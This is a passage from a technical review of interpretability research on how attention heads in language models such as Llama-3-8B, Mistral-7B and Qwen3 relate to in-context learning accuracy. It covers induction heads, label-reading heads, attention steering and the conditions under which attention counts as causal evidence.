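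On commonsense questions, the last layer of Mistral-7B gave 10.3 percent of its attention to relevant triples, 7.7 percent to irrelevant ones, and about 3 percent to neutral sentences of similar length. The difference between relevant and irrelevant triples was larger in the middle of the network. In Llama-3-8B, they received 9.6 and 9.3 percent in the first layer, but 7.5 and 2.6 percent at layer 20. In Mistral-7B, they received 6.9 and 3.6 percent at layer 20. This pattern makes sense because the first layer compares little more than the tokens themselves, while later layers can take relevance into account. Format may therefore explain attention in early layers better than in later ones.

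The next table relates more directly to accuracy. It separates questions that Mistral-7B got right only with the relevant triples ("fixed") from those it got right only without them ("broken"), and gives the percentage of last-layer attention from the answer's first token.

| Questions | Prompt | Demonstrations | Triples | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Without triples | 23.5 | – | 35.1 |
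| Fixed | With triples | 13.4 | 9.6 | 38.6 |
| Broken | Without triples | 22.8 | – | 36.4 |
| Broken | With triples | 13.3 | 10.3 | 40.1 |

Attention shifted in almost the same way whether the triples corrected the answer or made it wrong. In both cases, the demonstrations lost about ten points and the question gained three or four. If the question's share of attention alone determined accuracy, both groups should have improved. The content of the triples explains the difference better. For example, when a question asked where people keep travelling clothes, a triple about bedroom closets led the model away from "luggage". But the groups are small. In the main sample of 200 questions, triples corrected 14 answers and made 18 wrong.

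The evidence about attention is correlational, as Zhang and Zhang acknowledge, because they changed the text and never changed the attention weights directly. They tried two ways of rewriting the triples to attract less attention. The first, dispersal, put a phrase such as "Consider that" before each triple. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Change in attention to triples | Change in accuracy |
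|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Common sense | +15% | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | +25% | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | +59% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Common sense | −39% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | −29% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | −20% | −4.5 |

Dispersal lowered attention to the triples in Llama-3-8B and raised it in Mistral-7B, but accuracy fell in five of the six cases. Changes in accuracy also didn't match changes in attention with the second method, which turned the triples into ordinary sentences. In Llama-3-8B, this method reduced attention to the facts by 17 to 29 percent, while accuracy rose on one task, fell on another and stayed the same on the third. In Mistral-7B, attention changed less consistently and accuracy rose slightly on all three tasks. These results show no sign that attention has a strong effect on accuracy, but they can't rule out a modest one,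 because the margin of error with 200 questions per task is about 6.5 points.

### Training heads to attend to the correct labels

Attention changes have improved accuracy when researchers aimed them at particular tokens in particular heads. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, trained models on an objective defined only by attention weights. Their method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), uses classification prompts with four demonstrations. For each head that already gives much of its attention to the demonstrations' labels, the loss is

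L = A Σ a_i + B Σ (1 − a_i)

where a_i is the attention from the last position to label i. The first sum runs over labels that would be wrong for the query, and the second over labels that would be right. Heads that do not focus on labels contribute no loss. Training adjusts only the matrices that produce keys and query vectors, W_K and W_Q, and needs 512 prompts.

Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 66.6 to 80.2 percent in Llama-3-8B, from 50.1 to 67.7 in GPT2-XL and from 75.3 to 79.6 in Qwen2.5-32B. After training, attention had moved from wrong labels, sinks and other tokens to the correct labels. Cho and colleagues do not report the query's share of attention, but these heads did not need to give the query a larger share for accuracy to improve.

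Llama-3-8B reached 70.4 percent accuracy when training required all heads to attend to correct labels, compared with 80.1 percent for an otherwise similar version that required this only of label-focused heads. The difference was only 1.3 points in Falcon3-7B and almost zero in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the loss rewarded attention to correct labels but did not penalise attention to wrong ones, Llama-3-8B reached only 63.5 percent, below its accuracy before training. Cho and colleagues found that the reward alone turns too many heads into label-focused heads, at the expense of other functions.

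ABFT changes more than attention to correct labels. On TREC, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 46.7 to 55.7 percent even without demonstrations, when the prompt contained no labels. When the demonstrations lacked the correct label, accuracy rose from 13.5 to 68.7 percent. Part of this larger gain comes from the penalty on wrong labels, which stops the model from copying them. But the trained model also did better with these demonstrations than with none, which copying cannot explain because the correct label was not there to copy.

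The new matrices are also partly specific to the training task. On datasets not used for training, average accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 75.3 to 65.0 percent. Training the same matrices on the model's final answers raised accuracy more on the training task, to 82.1 percent compared with 79.6 percent for ABFT, but reduced it more on other tasks. Models trained this way also learned to attend to correct labels, which supports the view that such attention is useful, though it may not be sufficient.

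### Steering attention in prompts with images

Context-Aware Modulated Attention (CAMA) redirects attention without training. In *Make LVLMs Focus*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed it for models that answer questions about images when given demonstrations, each containing an image, a question and an answer. They had found that in the middle layers, more information flowed from the relevant demonstration to the answer when such models answered correctly than when they failed.

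CAMA works in two stages. In two early layers, it raises the logits of the image tokens that seem most related to each demonstration's question and answer. In seven middle layers, it selects the 20 percent of heads that attend most strongly from the query to the demonstrations. For demonstration i of n, it adds

w_i · (n − i + 1) / n

to the logits of the text and of the image tokens selected earlier. Here w_i measures the demonstration's similarity to the query, and the w_i sum to one. The second term favours early demonstrations, which the models tend to neglect. These are gentle changes. With eight equally similar demonstrations, the first gets a bonus of 0.125 and the last 0.016, which raises their weights by 13 and 2 percent before normalisation. The second stage adds nothing to the query, so within the selected heads it slightly lowers the query's share.

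CAMA improved accuracy in all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks, by 3.0 points on average. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method. These averages are calculated from their results for all four models on five of the benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 62.0% |
| Full method | 65.1% |
| First stage applied to all image tokens | 64.5% |
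| Second stage applied to all heads | 64.2% |
| Without the first stage | 64.2% |
| Without the second stage | 63.4% |

Selecting tokens and heads helped, but the less selective versions kept most of the gain. Those versions still gave larger bonuses to tokens or demonstrations with higher scores. A stricter control would add bonuses of the same size to random tokens in random heads, to show how much of the improvement depends on where the attention goes.

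### Why targeted changes can work where uniform ones fail

The effect of moving attention depends on the values at both ends of the move, and these differ from head to head. Let g_h be the amount by which a unit of attention in head h raises the right answer's score more when it goes to the query than when it goes to the demonstrations. If head h's query share changes by Δs_h, and the changes are small enough to ignore their effects on other heads, the score changes by

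Σ Δs_h · g_h, summed over heads

Suppose four heads have g_h of 6, 2, −3 and −5. Raising the query's share by 0.1 in all four changes the score by 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Raising it only in the first two adds 0.8, and also lowering it by 0.1 in the other two brings the total increase to 1.6. A uniform change can therefore move a lot of attention without affecting the answer, even though attention matters in every head. This could explain the null results for function words, where the bias acted on all heads and on every comma and preposition.

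A targeted method needs information about which heads and tokens to favour, and that information can itself account for some of the benefit. ABFT gets it from the correct answers to its training prompts. CAMA infers it from the similarity between demonstrations and the query, and from how attention to an image changes between the question and the answer.

MateICL is an apparent exception, since it treats all heads alike and still brings large gains. A uniform correction may work here because splitting a prompt into nine windows disturbs all heads in a similar way, giving each more sinks and more competing tokens than it had in training. If so, the factor should help much less in one continuous prompt with the same demonstrations, where the heads' attention is closer to what training produced. Ahmed and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would test the claim about the query's share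 in the setting where Yuan and colleagues first made it.

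## When is attention a faithful guide to what a model uses?

Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning improved Llama-3-8B most when it trained only the heads that already attended to labels. Researchers have to know which heads' attention matters to use attention this way or to explain an answer by it. They can choose heads by looking for a particular attention pattern, or by changing each head's output and measuring the effect on the answer.

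### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

Induction heads are the best-known heads with a characteristic attention pattern. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. If a text mentions Marie Curie and later repeats "Marie", the head attends to "Curie". The past-tense prompt ends with a colon, and the earlier colons were followed by "swam", "made" and "let", so an induction head attends to these outputs.

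Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for this pattern in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. At each token of the second copy, they recorded the head's attention weight on the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head's induction score is the average of these weights. They also gave each head a function-vector score, using the method of Todd and colleagues.

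The heads with the highest function-vector scores are mostly not the ones with the highest induction scores. The top 2 percent overlapped in only five models, and there by just 5 to 15 percent. But the scores are related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. One reason may be that both kinds of head attend to the same tokens. From the last position, GPT-J's function-vector heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, as an induction head would. It would then be hard to tell the two kinds apart from attention weights alone, even if they move different information.

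To compare the importance of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed 1 to 20 percent of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, except in the smallest model, where the effects were similar. The difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, but heads that scored high on both measures could have caused this. So they repeated the test, keeping the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

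This comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because they were selected in a way that closely resembles the test. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, but both steps measured correct answers after ten demonstrations. The induction score was computed on random tokens, with no task. The results show that a head's attention pattern on one kind of text can be a poor guide to its importance on another. Attention measured on the task itself might be a better guide.

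The choice of outcome also matters. Some earlier evidence for induction heads came instead from measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, came to a more favourable conclusion about induction heads. They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on artificial tasks. In one, the model labels "X H X H" as "Foo" because the letters repeat, and "Z E W F" as "Bar" because they don't. In another, "Foo" stands for mirrored sequences such as "X B V B X". They selected the 1 percent of heads with the highest induction scores and either replaced their outputs with averages or blocked only their induction pattern.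 With the pattern blocked, these heads can't attend from the final colon to the demonstrations' labels, because the labels are the tokens that followed earlier colons. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations.

| Model | Task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Only the pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
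| Llama-3-8B | Mirrored | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | Repeated | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B | Mirrored | 75.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 74.3 |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did slightly more. Most of what these heads contributed therefore depended on where they attended, which neither of Yin and Steinhardt's rankings could show. Removing the heads also mattered on ordinary tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing them reduced the benefit of ten demonstrations by 64 percent, compared with 12 percent when random heads were removed. Crosbie and Shutova did not test blocking the pattern alone on such tasks.

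The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may also have had high function-vector scores, because they did not exclude such heads. Copying also helps in their artificial tasks, since "Foo" is already in the prompt, whereas "took" is not. The block covers both right and wrong labels, so it shows that these heads need to read labels, but not that their attention picks out the right one.

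### Attention to the right label

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied how attention to labels changes with the answer. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J four sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and a fifth to classify. They selected attention heads that ranked highly both on how much accuracy fell without the head and on how much the head's own output raised the probability of the predicted label. This gave six "foo heads" and six "bar heads" in each model.

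Removing the foo heads from Llama-7B lowered its accuracy from 86 percent to almost zero when "foo" was right, but raised it from 89 to 99 percent when "bar" was right, because the model then answered "bar" nearly every time. Removing the bar heads raised accuracy on "foo" to 99 percent and lowered it on "bar" to 35 percent. The heads therefore matter a great deal, but each group mainly pushes the model towards one label.

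Yu and Ananiadou then compared prompts whose correct answer was "foo" with versions in which they had swapped the labels, making "bar" correct. The table shows how three quantities changed: the heads' attention to a label, how strongly the values at that label favoured one answer over the other, and the same preference after weighting the values by attention.

| Model | Heads and labels | Attention | Values | Weighted values |
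|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Foo heads, "foo" labels | −22% | +27% | −12% |
| Llama-7B | Bar heads, "bar" labels | +91% | −11% | +47% |
| GPT-J | Foo heads, "foo" labels | −43% | +14% | −40% |
| GPT-J | Bar heads, "bar" labels | +86% | −18% | +55% |

In every row, the weighted values changed in the same direction as attention and opposite to the values themselves, so attention explains the switch from "foo" to "bar" better than the values do.

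The reason attention shifted is less clear. In both versions, the two demonstrations of the query's class came last. A head that attended to the most recent labels would show the same shift, and a model that repeated the last label would always be right. When Yu and Ananiadou moved the matching "foo" demonstrations to the front, the foo heads attended less to "foo" and the bar heads attended more to "bar". Some of the attention in the original prompts was therefore due to the order of the demonstrations.

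### Reader heads

Gao and Gao separated these influences more carefully. They call the roughly ninety heads that match labels to the query in their "foo" and "bar" task "readers". To find out what the readers copy, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt and left the sentences in place. Patching only the values at the labels in nine upper layers reproduced 86 percent of the swap's effect on the answer. So the key, which stores the class of the preceding sentence, determines which labels get attention, and the value supplies the label.

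Because the role of each part is known, it is possible to predict how much attention the matching labels should get. For n matching labels out of N, the formula is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

where m is the head's total attention on the matching labels, L is how much higher a matching label's logit is than that of any other label, and c is the combined weight of the sink and all remaining tokens. L and c are constants for each head. For example, a head with L = 3 and c = 40 would put 0.72 of its attention on the matching labels when six of twelve match, and 0.45 when only two do. These values are typical of the sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B.

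Gao and Gao fitted the constants to prompts with 12 demonstrations and between two and six classes. The formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. With the same constants, it also predicted attention on prompts with only one label per class, with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04.

On prompts with 18 demonstrations, the median errors were about twice Gao and Gao's limit of 0.07, because each head divides a nearly fixed total amount of attention among the matching labels. In one head, attention per label fell by 30 percent when the number of matching labels rose from six to nine. A researcher who tracked a single label would conclude that extra demonstrations had diluted attention to it, even though the total across the matching labels had not fallen.

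A formula for where attention goes doesn't show how that attention affects the answer. To measure this effect, Gao and Gao ranked heads by the damage from removing each one, selected the top 20 readers and removed them together on new prompts. The odds of the correct label fell by a factor of 2.1, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed them by about 2 percent. They also patched in the readers' outputs from a prompt in which one demonstration's sentence belonged to the other class. This reproduced about 60 percent of the change in the answer between the two prompts, measured on a logarithmic scale.

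Removing the most important reader lowered the odds by only about 9 percent, so no single reader was necessary. One reader's attention can therefore illustrate how the model solves the task even though the model hardly depends on that reader.

The readers' attention can also overstate the last demonstration's influence. Readers attend more to recent labels, but with 12 demonstrations the intact model does not favour them on average. About two dozen other heads offset the readers' bias by lowering the score of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao removed those heads, the model favoured whichever label came last.

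Attention also matches influence less closely when the labels have meanings of their own. With labels such as "animal" and "food", about half of the model's preference for an answer followed the words' meanings, regardless of which class the demonstrations assigned them to. Gao and Gao found that this half came mainly from outside the circuit, so the readers' attention is a poor guide to it.

### Attention to a hidden map

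Matsutani and colleagues measured attention in a task where the useful information is spread over many tokens. Each square of a grid is named after a fruit. The model reads a random walk over the grid as a list of fruits, followed by pairs in which the second fruit lies two squares to the right of the first. It must then complete another such pair. A demonstration is a complete example of this task, with its own walk, pairs and answer, and with the fruits rearranged on the grid.

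Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters became more accurate when given up to 32 demonstrations. A probe identified neighbouring squares about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had formed a map of the grid even without them. Matsutani and colleagues argue that demonstrations lead the models to use this map more.

As part of their evidence, they measured what fraction of the last position's attention to the query's walk and pairs went to the walk. This fraction was higher with 16 demonstrations than with none, mainly in the middle and later layers, whether or not they accounted for the length of the value vectors. Because the fraction excludes attention to the demonstrations, the walk's share of all attention could still have fallen.

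To test whether the map has a causal role, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the activations at the walk's tokens. For comparison, they removed random directions, matching the number of dimensions and the size of the change. This table shows how much the log probability of the right answer fell, averaged over five grids from their results.

| Model | Map removed, 0 shots | Map removed, 16 shots | Random, 0 shots | Random, 16 shots |
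|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 |

Removing the map did more damage, relative to random removal, with 16 demonstrations than with none. This held for all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In this relative sense, the intervention results are consistent with the attention measurements.

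The agreement is much weaker for absolute damage. Removing the map did more damage with demonstrations on all five grids in the largest model, but on only three of ten in the two smaller models. Random removal did less damage with demonstrations in every case. The average increase in the smaller models therefore comes entirely from random removal doing less damage. The demonstrations may have made those models less sensitive to disturbance in general, without making them rely more on the map.

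A shortcut could also explain the shift in attention. On a grid with 16 squares, the pairs and the query use 13 fruits, which leaves three possible answers. A model can find these three by checking which fruits in the walk have not been used yet, regardless of the order of the walk. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk, the Qwen3 models were nearly as accurate as before. More attention to the walk would be just as useful for this shortcut as for reading the map. But the shortcut does not fully explain the models' accuracy, because when they chose one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more often than chance.

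### Attention to scores

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied prompts whose examples differ in quality. A model sees eight earlier attempts at a task, each with a numerical score, and has to produce a better one. One task is to write prompts that help a model solve arithmetic problems. In all five models tested, attempts with higher scores received more attention. The rank correlation between score and attention, averaged over all layers and heads, was 0.29 to 0.43.

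Position could produce such a correlation, because the prompts listed the attempts from the lowest score to the highest. A head that gave each later attempt slightly more attention would reach a correlation of 1 without using the scores. The best evidence against this comes from a version of the reading-comprehension task without scores, where the correlation between attention and quality was 0.04, compared with 0.45 with scores. If that version kept the attempts in the same order, position alone had almost no effect.

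A second control is harder to interpret. When Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores among the attempts, the correlation in the heads that followed scores most closely fell to 0.03, but they don't specify whether they compared attention with the original or the shuffled scores. If they used the original scores, the drop suggests that the heads had responded to the displayed numbers and not to the quality of the text. If they used the shuffled scores, it suggests that the heads did not follow the displayed numbers at all.

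The average also hides large differences between heads. Each model had 7 to 31 heads whose attention logits correlated above 0.6 with the scores. Kaneko and Baldwin multiplied these heads' outputs by 1.5 or 0.5 and measured how closely the scores matched changes in the probability of each attempt. Amplifying the heads strengthened this relationship by 15 to 23 percent, and weakening them reduced it by 31 to 42 percent. Scaling random heads in the same way changed it by at most 4 percent.

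In this case, choosing heads by their attention found heads that matter. Unlike the induction score, the selection used attention on the task itself. However, scaling a head's output changes what it contributes from every token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention to the scores. It also measured the probability of repeating old attempts, not the quality of new ones.

In another experiment, Kaneko and Baldwin set only the activations at the score tokens to zero, one layer at a time. The relationship between score and probability weakened most when they did this near the layers where attention followed the scores most closely, as one would expect if those layers take information from the scores.

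### Conditions for treating attention as evidence

The first requirement is to select the heads with a causal test on the same kind of prompt that the explanation is about. When labels were real words, Gao and Gao found 110 additional heads in Qwen3-4B that affected the answer. The most important of these put 0.4 to 0.7 of their attention on labels that matched the answer. They attended the same way when the labels were arbitrary, but removing these heads then made little difference. A high induction score can be even more misleading. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 heads with the highest scores kept other heads' attention on the sink, and removing them made the correct label more likely.

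To interpret attention to a position, we must also know what information that position holds, which can change from layer to layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration's sentence and patched the keys and values at the labels. Patching layers 0 to 6 reproduced about 9 percent of the effect on the answer, while patching layers 7 to 13 reproduced about 65 percent. Attention to a label in the earliest layers is therefore weak evidence that the model is using the class of the sentence before it. In the grid task, the role of the walk is uncertain in every layer, since the model can use it as a map or as a list of fruits.

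Attention sinks need separate treatment, including a check on whether they contribute anything, because their contribution can depend on the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the sink is the first word of the prompt. When Gao and Gao set its value to zero in the layers with readers, the odds of the correct label fell by 28 percent on prompts without repeated labels, but by only 3 percent on prompts with them.

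Depending on its values, a head can push the model towards the label it attends to less. On prompts where "foo" was right, the bar heads that Yu and Ananiadou found in Llama-7B gave 0.37 of their attention to "foo" labels and 0.20 to "bar" labels. They still pushed the model towards "bar", because the values at the "bar" labels strongly favoured "bar", while those at the "foo" labels hardly favoured either answer.

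An intervention is needed to show how much a difference in attention matters. Yu and Ananiadou removed the influence of position from attention in their twelve selected heads and added the recalculated outputs to the final prediction. Across different orders of the same demonstrations, attention in these heads then varied 40 percent less in Llama-7B and 38 percent less in GPT-J, while accuracy varied only 23 and 11 percent less, respectively. Attention in these heads therefore caused part of the models' sensitivity to order, but most of that sensitivity remained.
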